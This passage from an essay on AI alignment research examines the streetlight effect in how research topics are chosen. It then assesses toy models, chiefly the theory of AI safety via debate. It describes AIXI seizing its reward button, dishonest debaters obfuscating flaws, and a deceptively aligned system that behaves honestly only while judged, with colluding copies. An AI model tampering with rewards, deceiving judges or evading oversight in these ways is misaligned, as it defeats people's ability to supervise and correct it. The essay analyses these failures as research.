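Flinching would add to the effect of selection. If half the recruits who would have started on hard problems flinch and choose easier ones, 25 recruits start on hard problems each year and 75 on easier ones. The numbers of researchers then settle at about 42 and 375, or about one to nine.

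This model is hard to test. Wentworth writes that a person who has lost one excuse will promptly find another, so nothing Carol says could count in her favour. But the same statement can be an excuse or a good reason. Carol might say that her problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, and that was true of ARC's backdoor game.

His best evidence is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of Baba Is You, a puzzle game, at the first attempt. Participants apparently very reliably introduced an assumption and insisted that the level was impossible without it. But each level has a solution, so an organizer can show participants that their assumption was wrong, which nobody can yet do for Carol.

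### Testimony from researchers

One commenter under Wentworth's post asked whether anybody really flinches like this. In their experience, people who point out an important new difficulty, such as tampering with sensors, gain respect for it. Another commenter insisted that it happens. They said that five years earlier, researchers had more or less admitted that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would look for funding for something vaguely related to AI safety. The researchers in this account chose deliberately, which supports an explanation based on the need for money and friends better than one based on reflex.

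Estimates of how common the problem is differ widely. A commenter who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. The sceptic thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem, and named ARC as one of the good organizations, but acknowledged that academia and training programmes might be very different. Both could be right about the people they knew, though their estimates also depend on what each considers the main problem.

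Wentworth blames streetlighting on recruitment. He says most newcomers arrive through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They are fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, and he thinks that seeing a way into the hard problems takes roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. Kwa disputed this, saying that dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning already worked on alignment, and that the typical participant in MATS, a well-known training programme, was by then a physics PhD or an experienced technical professional. If Wentworth is right that most of the field is still streetlighting, a technical background has not prevented it.

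Kwa thinks incentives explain more than ability does. He would reward plans that at least try to work for superintelligent systems, and pay more to researchers whose results are hard to show to others. In the example with Alice and Bob, these changes would raise the 40% directly. Wentworth's physicists would raise it only if they produced something visible before their first grant ran out. One researcher, whose experience fits Kwa's account, had stopped chasing papers to understand things more deeply, and would have done so sooner without short grants that required visible progress.

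The forum that hosted Wentworth's post reviewed its 2024 posts around January 2026. One reviewer gave the post −4 points and called it unhelpful on balance, partly because of its mistakes about the background of MATS participants. The reviewer added that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work, so Wentworth was holding alignment to an unusually high standard. The reviewer stands by a comment from the year before that was evidently Kwa's, so the review is not an independent opinion.

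Another reviewer gave the post +4 and found its description of flinching insightful. But this reviewer doubted that researchers have to aim at the hard problem, since people with good enough taste can do great work by following their curiosity. The reviewer also suggested that it may be a mistake to think of alignment as a field that exists to solve one given problem. Someone who accepts this can agree with everything the post says about Carol without objecting to what she works on.

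In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that incentives or a strong wish to matter can also influence what people study. The future could go in so many ways, he argues, that people can easily find reasons why their research will have an impact, and these motives can lead them to the possibilities that suit them. His main example is the research at OpenAI that led to ChatGPT. Some of the people involved had proposed theories of how to supervise very capable AI, but their engineering work soon had little to do with those theories. He thinks many of them wanted to do something that felt important, and that highly influential work tends to come with money, prestige and closeness to power.

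Training large language models was not an easy problem, so this is an example of motivated reasoning but not of the streetlight effect. It also concerns engineering far more than theory. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, includes himself in the criticism. While writing, he looked up an old post that had challenged the field's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and discovered that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was afraid that the community would alienate OpenAI. His admission is better evidence than a guess about other people's motives, though it rests on one person's memory of a single vote.

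### Rubies and diamonds

Economists have studied the streetlight effect in the laboratory. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, had 180 participants in Vienna search for gems online. Five players face five mountains, each with one kind of gem. A mountain holds a topaz with a probability of 60%, a ruby with 20% and a diamond with 20%. A round goes as follows:

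1. The players choose mountains one after another. They see what earlier players chose, but not what is inside.
2. Everybody sees the gems in the chosen mountains, and all players receive the full value of their gem, even if several chose the same mountain.
3. The players choose again, in the same order, and are paid again.

In some rounds, the experimenters revealed the gem in one mountain before the start. When it was a ruby, this information did harm.

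One set of values was 1 for a topaz, 6 for a ruby and 11 for a diamond. A player who takes the known ruby twice earns 12. A player who explores alone can expect only $0.6\times1+0.2\times6+0.2\times11=4$ from the first choice. On the second, this player takes the diamond if there was one and otherwise the ruby, for an average of $0.2\times11+0.8\times6=7$. The total is 11, so taking the ruby twice is better. But if the group explores all four unknown mountains, the chance of finding a diamond is $1-0.8^4$, or about 59%. The second choice is then worth about 8.95 to everyone, and the explorers can expect about 13 in total. A player who takes the ruby while the others explore does best, with about 15, so everyone prefers to leave the exploring to others and nobody explores.

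Over 720 rounds, the participants behaved much as this predicts. Revealing a ruby reduced the share of unknown mountains that groups explored by 38.6 percentage points, compared with rounds that began without information. It also reduced their earnings by about 5% and their chance of finding a diamond, when there was one, by 56%. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference, and revealing a diamond helped a great deal.

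Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a major breakthrough afterwards was 16 percentage points less likely than if all the early candidates had looked poor. Such a finding delayed breakthroughs by 2.8 years on average. For example, a 1982 study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, a rare disorder that leaves people with extremely little HDL cholesterol. The study drew researchers towards that gene, but the cause was in a different one.

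Promising diseases may differ from unpromising ones in other ways, but the result held up when the economists accounted for this. They used the fact that scientists can study a gene more cheaply if laboratory mice have it too. Such genes tend to get attention early, and whether they turn out to be moderately promising for a given disease is partly luck.

The streetlight in this research is a ruby, a decent option that everybody knows about, whereas Wentworth thinks the easy problems in alignment contribute nothing to the ones that matter. Competition also reduced the harm, which his account would not lead us to expect. The harm was smaller when only the first three players to choose a mountain were paid, and it disappeared when only the first was paid. If theorists get little credit for repeating a known kind of result, the same pressure might push some of them toward less explored problems.

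### Genes that biologists ignore

Research on human genes offers a more direct test of whether ease decides what people study. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 genes, such as a gene's length and how much of its product cells contain. They trained a model on 90% of the genes and used it to predict the number of publications on each of the rest. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A model using only 15 features reached 0.61, and biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

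Early attention also lasts. The 16% of genes that scientists had written about by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. A similar model, which also used the dates when biologists first reported related genes in other species, predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding everything in a large database about the genes' roles in disease raised the correlation only to 0.73. The disease information alone gave 0.43.

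Ease was not the only influence. The most studied genes were three to five times more likely to show signs of medical importance, such as a low tolerance for mutations, but they received about thirteen times as much attention. Some features may reflect both ease and importance, since a gene active in many tissues is easier to detect and could well matter more. But the old obstacles don't explain why the neglect continues. About 27% of genes had never had a full publication of their own, even though data that could help plan an experiment already existed for 83% of these.

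Stoeger and one of his co-authors, Luís Amaral, later joined other researchers to look for the stage at which biologists drop unfamiliar genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined experiments that test thousands of genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed significantly in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. A low number is expected because no abstract has room for thousands of genes, but the 161 were much better known than the rest. The experiments had found the unfamiliar genes, and the scientists left them out when they wrote up the results.

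Richardson and colleagues found no citation penalty that would explain why researchers stay with well-studied genes. Since 2001, papers about less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers about popular ones, and for the large experiments themselves, the choice of genes made little difference. Researchers who choose little-studied genes may still find it harder to get jobs and grants, and Stoeger and colleagues thought that such genes could be a risk for junior scientists. Even if the commenter is right that alignment researchers gain respect for pointing out new difficulties, most of them might still stay with familiar ones.

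None of these studies measured AI safety theory. They make it plausible that ease and early results can shape what a field studies for decades, even when its researchers are competent and mean well. But biologists can show that the attention a gene gets doesn't match its importance because they have separate evidence of importance, such as how badly people tolerate mutations in the gene. To show the same for alignment theory, someone would need a ranking of its problems by importance that doesn't rest on one researcher's intuition, and Christiano, Soares, Wentworth and Kwa could not agree on such a ranking.

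## The defence of toy models as steps towards the full problem

Theorists defend a toy model as a step towards the full problem, and few claim that it contains the whole danger. The plan is to solve the simple version, add back part of what it left out, and solve the new version. If this works, a model can omit the hard part of a danger and still help researchers reach it. The method might even help researchers who disagree about what the hard part is.

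### Chess with an unlimited computer

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play chess. He argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside it. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess. Wheels and gears can carry out a calculation, he reasoned, because each step follows from the one before, but in chess the opponent is free to choose, so the position doesn't determine the next move.

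Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess showed what Poe had missed, that a program doesn't need to know what its opponent will do if it has a reply to every possible move. Shannon described a program that lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. (Every game ends, because there is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.) The program scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then works backwards. On its own turns it takes the highest available score, and on the opponent's turns it assumes the lowest. Suppose one move lets the opponent choose between a win and a loss for the program, and another lets the opponent choose between a win for the program and a draw. The first move is worth −1 and the second 0, so the program plays the second.

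No computer could run this program. Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ possible games, and checking them all at a billion games a second would take more than $10^{100}$ years. In the same paper he then described programs that look only a few moves ahead and give the resulting positions rough scores, for example by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 47 years later. Its builders needed several new ideas, such as a way to skip lines of play that can't affect the choice, but Deep Blue still searched ahead and worked backwards from the scores.

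Yudkowsky uses this history to argue that if nobody could solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, nobody understands it yet. Any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one, so people who can't write a program for the unlimited computer can't write one for a real computer either. He thinks AI safety is still where chess was in Poe's time, because nobody can write a program that would be a safe superintelligence even with unlimited computing power.

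That doesn't mean researchers should look for the unlimited version first. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the theory of heat engines in 1824. Language model developers have also got much further by training systems than anyone has by explaining them. But steam engineers could learn from exploded boilers, and Yudkowsky expects that the first serious failure of a very capable AI may leave nobody to learn from it. His case for theory first is strongest for people who share that expectation.

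### A cannonball in orbit

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) makes the same case in a world that has aeroplanes but lacks Newton's physics. Researchers at an institute that wants rockets to reach the Moon study how a cannonball fired from a perfectly round, airless planet could circle it forever. A sceptic finds this absurd, since nobody plans to travel by cannon and a real rocket will have to deal with weather. A researcher replies that they don't yet know where to point a rocket even without weather.

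With Newton's physics the cannonball problem is short. A ball fired horizontally falls 4.9 metres in the first second, however fast it is going. The ground falls away too, because the planet is round. If the planet has the Earth's radius $R$ of 6.37 million metres, the ground at a distance $x$ is about $x^2/2R$ below a straight line, and

$$\frac{x^2}{2R}=4.9\ \text{m}\quad\text{gives}\quad x\approx7{,}900\ \text{m}$$

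At 7.9 kilometres a second, the ball falls exactly as fast as the ground curves away from it. The International Space Station, about 400 kilometres up, travels at about 7.7 kilometres a second. The toy model's speed is within 3% of the station's, and the model explains why the station stays up.

The analogy is persuasive partly because readers know that the cannonball was the right thing to study. People without Newton's physics could instead have studied a perfect wing in air that never gets thinner, which is an equally tidy problem but wouldn't have helped them reach the Moon. The dialogue makes a good case for simplifying, but it gives theorists no way to tell which simplification keeps the part that matters. Yudkowsky tries to fill this gap with his warnings against simplifying away the confusing part or hiding it behind a letter.

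### A square in a triangle

Starting with an easier problem is also standard advice in mathematics. In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya tells readers who are stuck to try a related problem first, or to keep part of the condition and drop the rest. One of his examples is the problem of drawing a square inside a given triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides.

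Take the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (2, 4):

1. Drop the condition that a corner must touch the right-hand side. Squares of many sizes now qualify. If the height is $s$, the upper left corner is at $(s/2,\,s)$, and the upper right one is at $(3s/2,\,s)$.
2. Look at what the missing condition has left open. The upper right corners of all these squares lie on one straight line, $y=\tfrac23x$.
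3. Restore the condition. The line meets the right-hand side, $y=6-x$, at (3.6, 2.4), so the square has sides of 2.4.

The easier problem, with one condition dropped, has infinitely many solutions, and nearly all of them are wrong answers to the original. It helps because the solver keeps track of what the dropped condition would have settled. In his checklist, Pólya also asks whether the solver has used the whole condition. Wentworth complains that researchers who flinch from a hard problem simplify it but never return to the conditions they dropped.

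### AIXI and its reward

A precise model can also make a failure undeniable. The best-known example in AI safety is AIXI, Hutter's reward-maximizing agent with unlimited computing power. At each step $t$, AIXI chooses

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The first part resembles Shannon's program. AIXI considers every action $a$, everything it might perceive next ($e$, which includes the reward $r$), and so on until the last step $m$, and it chooses the best option at each of its turns. The last sum measures how likely each future is. It covers every computer program $q$ that could be producing what AIXI perceives, and each extra bit of a program's length $\ell(q)$ halves its weight.

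Suppose a person presses a button to send AIXI a reward of 1 whenever it does a task well, and AIXI gets this reward on half of its steps. With 1,000 steps left, it can expect a total reward of 500 if it keeps working. It could instead spend ten steps taking control of the button and then collect the reward on the other 990. Its experience so far fits both programs in which the reward depends on good work and programs in which the reward depends on the button. If the second kind has 60% of the weight, and the first kind gives no reward once AIXI controls the button, then taking control has an expected reward of $0.6\times990=594$, so AIXI takes control.

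When someone informally predicts this failure for "an AI that seeks reward", others can always reply that nobody meant that sort of AI. Yudkowsky considers AIXI a turning point because its formula rules out this reply. The failure also doesn't depend on AIXI's unlimited computing power, since a much weaker agent that noticed the button could do the same calculation.

The same formula cannot represent other failures. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, uses AIXI both as an inspiration and as a foil. One such failure is that an agent can damage itself, as with Yudkowsky's anvil. Another is that a real agent may be too small to hold even one complete description of its world, whereas AIXI can consider every possible world because it is larger than all of them. This limit undermines many of the guarantees that theorists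 have proved for agents like AIXI. A precise model therefore exposes only the failures that its objects can represent.

### Idealizations that somebody means to remove

Philosophers of science have studied when an unrealistic model deserves trust. In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), Ernan McMullin looked at simplifications that scientists make to get started and later correct. He argued that if the model itself suggests a correction that works, this is evidence that the model was right about something.

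Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is a good illustration. Bohr first treated the nucleus as if it were infinitely heavy, so that it stayed still while an electron circled it. On this assumption, one constant in the spectrum of helium that has lost an electron should be exactly 4 times as large as in hydrogen. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr let the nucleus move, as any real object would under the pull of an electron. With $m$ for the electron's mass and $M$ for each nucleus's, the ratio becomes

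$$4\times\frac{1+m/M_{\text{H}}}{1+m/M_{\text{He}}}\approx4.0016$$

Bohr didn't need a new idea to fix the error. He only had to stop ignoring something that he knew he had ignored.

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) contrasts this practice with building minimalist models, which keep only the main causes of something and which nobody intends to make more realistic. *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), by Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann, distinguishes toy models by whether they apply a well-confirmed theory. Those that do, as the cannonball model applies Newton's, can explain how something actually happens, while the rest can explain only how it might happen. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, people on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and whole neighbourhoods become segregated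 even when everybody would be content in a mixed one. This may be why a real city is segregated, but somebody would have to study the city to find out.

AI safety has no equivalent of Newton's theory, so most of its toy models stand alone. The off-switch game proves that a goal-directed machine can prefer to keep its off switch, and Carey's sign-error example proves that a machine built on the same principle can ignore it. Both results are complete, because one example is enough to show that something is possible, and a warning often needs no more than that. A guarantee also requires someone to show that the real AI matches the one in the model in every way the proof relies on. A theorist who calls a guarantee "a first step" is promising the kind of correction that McMullin described, and that promise has value only if someone makes the correction.

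### An agent that looks for the exception

There is a serious objection to borrowing this reasoning from physics. If gravity is 1% stronger than an engineer assumed, the calculated orbital speed is wrong by about half a per cent. The slightly false assumption causes only a slight error because nothing is searching for conditions in which the formula fails. An AI that maximizes a score does search for such conditions, whether or not anybody intended it to.

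Suppose a designer values an action of size $x$ at $x$, and its true value is

$$x-\frac{x^3}{10{,}000}$$

An agent that can choose any number up to 10 will choose 10, where the designer's formula is wrong by 1%. With the same formula, a stronger agent that can go up to 200 will choose 200, where the true value is −600. No test on the weaker agent would have revealed the problem. *Embedded Agency* treats this as a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people use it as a target. Strong optimization takes the agent outside the range where the measure and the goal agree, often with little or no warning.

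Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes, and the agent's objective includes only some of them. They assume that more of each attribute is always better for the person and that the attributes draw on limited resources. Once the resources are fully used, one attribute can rise only if another falls. An agent that keeps optimizing then drives the attributes missing from its objective towards their lowest possible levels. They also worked out the conditions under which this makes the person's overall utility fall without limit.

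In an invented example with two attributes, a person has ten hours between one working day and the next, which they split between watching videos ($x$ hours) and sleeping ($y$ hours). Their utility is $\ln x+3\ln y$, but the video app maximizes $x$.

| Hours watching | Hours sleeping | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.59 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.96 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.44 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −4.62 |
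| 9.99 | 0.01 | −11.51 |

A weak app makes this person better off, since one hour of videos was less than they wanted. A stronger app with the same objective ruins them. But the result depends on the assumptions. If the app could never take the last six hours of sleep, the person would end up with a utility of 6.76, still better than where they started.

Defenders of toy models can reply that this result also came from an extremely simple toy model, and that theorists could use the model to look for remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the person does better if the objective refers to the whole state of the world, for example by telling the agent to leave everything else as it is, or if the person can revise the objective as the agent goes along. Another proposed remedy is quantilization, which *Embedded Agency* describes as a formal way to optimize without optimizing too hard.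 The agent takes a source of fairly safe actions, such as what a person might do, and picks at random from the 1% that score best. If one in a million of the person's actions would be a disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the agent's will be, however wrong the scores are.

The reply is fair, but the objection still changes how much a theorem about safety is worth. An approximately true assumption may be good enough for a toy model of superposition, where nothing in the model works against the analysis, but not for a guarantee about an agent that benefits if the assumption is false. One remedy, used in cryptography, is to prove that the guarantee holds against every strategy the agent could follow. The SSH proof did this and still failed, because the attackers used a strategy that the model did not include.

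### Debate with unlimited debaters

AI safety via debate is a good test of the defence because theorists have spent eight years adding back what the first model left out. It is also a fair test because Bob, Wentworth's example of a researcher who picks an easier problem and keeps his funding, works on debate.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to win debates judged by a person. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The method is meant to let people judge answers they could never have found or checked alone, and it depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

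In their theoretical model, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Without help, the algorithm can answer only questions in the class P, which it can solve quickly. If one AI can show it a solution, it can judge questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two AIs debate for a polynomial number of turns and play perfectly, it can judge any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

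Counting primes shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose one debater, the proposer, claims that there are 26:

1. The proposer has to say how many are in each half, and claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The second number should be 10.
2. The other debater, the challenger, points to the upper half as the lie.
3. The proposer splits that half in the same way, and the challenger again picks the part with the wrong count.
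4. After at most seven rounds the dispute is about a single number, such as whether 99 is prime. The judge divides by 3.

Doubling the range adds only one round, so the same judge could settle a dispute about more numbers than anybody could check. The complete justification is an enormous tree, like Shannon's tree of chess games, and the debate follows one path through it.

Irving and colleagues called these results only analogies and listed five ways in which their model oversimplified, including that real questions may be too long to show a judge and that human time is expensive. They also worried that people may believe whatever they want to hear or fail to follow a long debate, and they did not know whether training would reach honest play and stay there. Their only computer experiment was small, and they trained only the judge, a classifier of handwritten digits. Two agents, which chose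 their moves by searching ahead, took turns revealing pixels of a digit to the judge, whose accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The challenger in the example always knows which half contains the lie. A debater with unlimited computing power could work this out, but real debaters have limited power. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that when people played the debaters, a dishonest one could break an easy question down into hard ones. The honest debater then knew there was a mistake somewhere but couldn't find it. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

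Prime numbers also illustrate this, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime, and the number is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. (Much internet encryption relies on this.) The dishonest proposer says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the challenger can only guess which, and has to guess again after the next split. The judge could run the quick test here, but most questions have no such test.

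This illustrates the critique's third premise. The 2018 model left out the debaters' limits, and its solution failed when people with limits played the game. The optimization objection also predicts this failure, since the dishonest debater wins by steering towards questions where the assumption is false. The people who found the failure in an experiment wanted debate to work, and one of them had helped to invent it.

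### Debate for limited debaters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) adds computational limits to the model of debate. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. In one of the protocols, the proposer writes out every step of an argument, and the challenger works through the same steps to find any mistake. The challenger then points to a step that it says is wrong, and a human judge checks only that step, however long the argument is.

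The 2023 model also has a more realistic judge. The 2018 judge was an algorithm that always gives the same answer, but a person asked the same question twice may give different answers. The 2023 model therefore treats each human answer as partly random. At each step the proposer states the probability that a person would say yes, and the challenger can dispute the figure. If the challenger accepts it, they draw the answer at random using that probability. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop the whole part, so neither can control the result alone. This works as long as small changes in the probabilities have only a small effect on the final answer. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

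In exchange, the 2023 paper covers a smaller range of problems, because the proposer has to write out a complete argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. The 2018 proposal was attractive because nobody would ever have to produce the whole tree. A critic could fairly say that the 2023 paper escaped obfuscated arguments by giving up the arguments in which they occur. The paper acknowledges this, and it lists as an open problem whether some model in between could do without the full written argument. It also leaves open what happens if the judge is reliably wrong about some questions, since shared prejudices don't cancel out over many answers the way random errors do.

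### Estimating where the mistake is

Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) brings back the splitting of claims, but the challenger no longer has to find the false claim and only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The proposer then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. If the proposer is right, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the error. If it is wrong, it loses a corresponding amount.

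Suppose a dishonest proposer splits a question into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The challenger gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the proposer picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer repeats the trick, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. Obfuscation no longer helps the proposer, because a proposer who doesn't know where the flaw is can't tell which estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a challenger with somewhat more computing power than the proposer can always find estimates that the proposer can't exploit on average.

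Honest proposers now have a harder time, since a challenger could defeat a good argument by being slightly too doubtful about many claims at once. The paper therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors in the claims it rests on can grow only by a factor of $\rho$:

$$\text{if each claim is wrong with probability at most }\epsilon,\ \text{the conclusion is wrong with probability at most }\rho\,\epsilon$$

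If a conclusion follows from the majority of 99 studies, and 66 support it, then 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it. An adversary who wants to overturn it every time, and spreads the errors evenly, has to make each supporting study wrong with probability 17/66, or about a quarter, so $\rho$ is about 4. A proof with 99 essential steps fails if any step is wrong. The adversary can make it fail every time with an error probability of 1/99, or about 1%, for each step, so its $\rho$ is 99.

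Only honest proposers need their arguments to be stable. If an argument is unstable, the challenger can still avoid losing to a false claim, but some true claims will also fail. The protocol can't distinguish these true claims from false ones, so it rejects both, which is safer than accepting both. Mathematical proofs are among the arguments it rejects, and the paper suggests that debaters could hand these to a program like Lean.

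The guarantee still covers questions only on average, so a debater could gain by lying about a few of them. It also assumes that the proposer chooses a strategy first and the challenger responds to it, and training has to reproduce this order. The bound on the challenger's work contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three claims and over a billion for ten. The example with 99 studies illustrates stability well, but debating it in a single split would be infeasible under this bound.

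A footnote in the July 2026 revision reports that the main theorem of an earlier version was wrong. Its definition of stability used the probability of each claim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each claim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error and are now among the authors. Wentworth could still be right that debate is irrelevant to the main danger, but the error suggests that this part of the work on debate is not easy. It also supports the case for precision, because nobody could have found such an error in the informal idea that debaters should avoid fragile arguments.

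### Results from 2026

In October 2026 three of the co-authors and Brown-Cohen removed two of the remaining assumptions. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the challenger first checks whether the argument is too sensitive to errors. If it is, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks one of the claims at random, with probabilities it can calculate from the structure of the argument alone, so it doesn't have to estimate anything.

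Take the 99 studies again, and suppose the proposer is lying when it says that 66 support the conclusion. If the majority is really against the conclusion, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A challenger who picks one of them at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If each study rests on 99 further claims of the same kind, and each of those on 99 more, the full argument has $99^3$, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom. The challenger reaches a false one with a probability of at least

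$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^3=\tfrac1{64}$$

and 300 repetitions of the debate would expose the lie with a probability of about 99%. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the conclusion, one false claim could overturn it, and the proposer would lose for relying on such a fragile majority even if it was telling the truth.

This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better in this framework. If an argument has $d$ levels and a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ at each split, then for anyone who asks for $m$ human judgements, some set of judgements would reverse the conclusion, and they would notice it with a probability of at most $m/\rho^d$. When $\rho^d$ is 64, someone who asks for six judgements would miss such a reversal more than 90% of the time, even if they had an honest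 challenger's help and could see the whole argument.

Like all earlier theory of debate, the proof treats human judgement as a black box that one can query but not inspect. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing this assumption, although they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as computer scientists do with an algorithm. The negative result is still very informative, because theorists can learn from it which assumption to change.

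Other theorists have changed different parts of the model. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater and extends proofs by a single AI to computations that depend on a black box. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the computation tolerates a small share of wrong answers from the box, or if the box has a certain algebraic structure. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate's transcript the judge has to read, which earlier theory had not analysed, and finds that very little can be enough.

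Two more papers are less encouraging. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules, tell the truth and still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most of the positive experimental results come from settings where the judge can't see the reference material. A real judge would often have that material, and restoring it might remove much of the benefit.

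### When a toy model is a step

The history of debate suggests three conditions for a toy model to count as a step towards the full problem. Someone has to identify what the model leaves out, someone has to try to add it back, and the result then has to either still hold or fail in an informative way.

Irving and colleagues met the first condition in 2018, when they wrote that they allowed their models arbitrary computational power. The SSH proof didn't meet it, and researchers discovered what the proof had left out only when they attacked the protocol.

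Many toy models stall at the second condition. ARC says openly that its contest uses networks with random weights, and extending the work to trained networks is still only planned. Work on the problem of an agent that has to trust its successor remained entirely theoretical for roughly nine years. There is no rule for how long a theorist may go on calling a model a first step. If Wentworth is right about how funders choose, returning to what the model left out is also bad for a theorist's career, because a new result in the old model is easier to get.

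Researchers learn much more from some failures than from others. Theorists learned from the obfuscated arguments of 2020 that a debater may know an argument has a flaw but be unable to find it. This led them to ask how many claims must be wrong before a conclusion fails, and the answer turned out to determine which arguments this kind of debate can handle. When Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agent did worse after they gave it more auxiliary goals, they could tell that something was wrong but couldn't identify the cause.

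A model can meet all three conditions for one omission without addressing another. Theorists have added the debaters' limited computing power and the randomness of human answers back into models of debate. They have done much less about judges who share a mistake, and the theorems still describe debaters that play to win. In the 2023 proposal, people judge debates only during training. Afterwards, users trust the proposer's answer unless the challenger objects. A deceptively aligned system could debate honestly while people are judging and stop once they no longer are. If both debaters are copies of that system, the challenger may have no incentive to object. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they expected such problems to require other methods alongside debate. Someone who thinks, like Soares, that the hard part is what an AI does after training can accept every theorem about debate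 since 2018 without seeing any of them as a step towards solving it.
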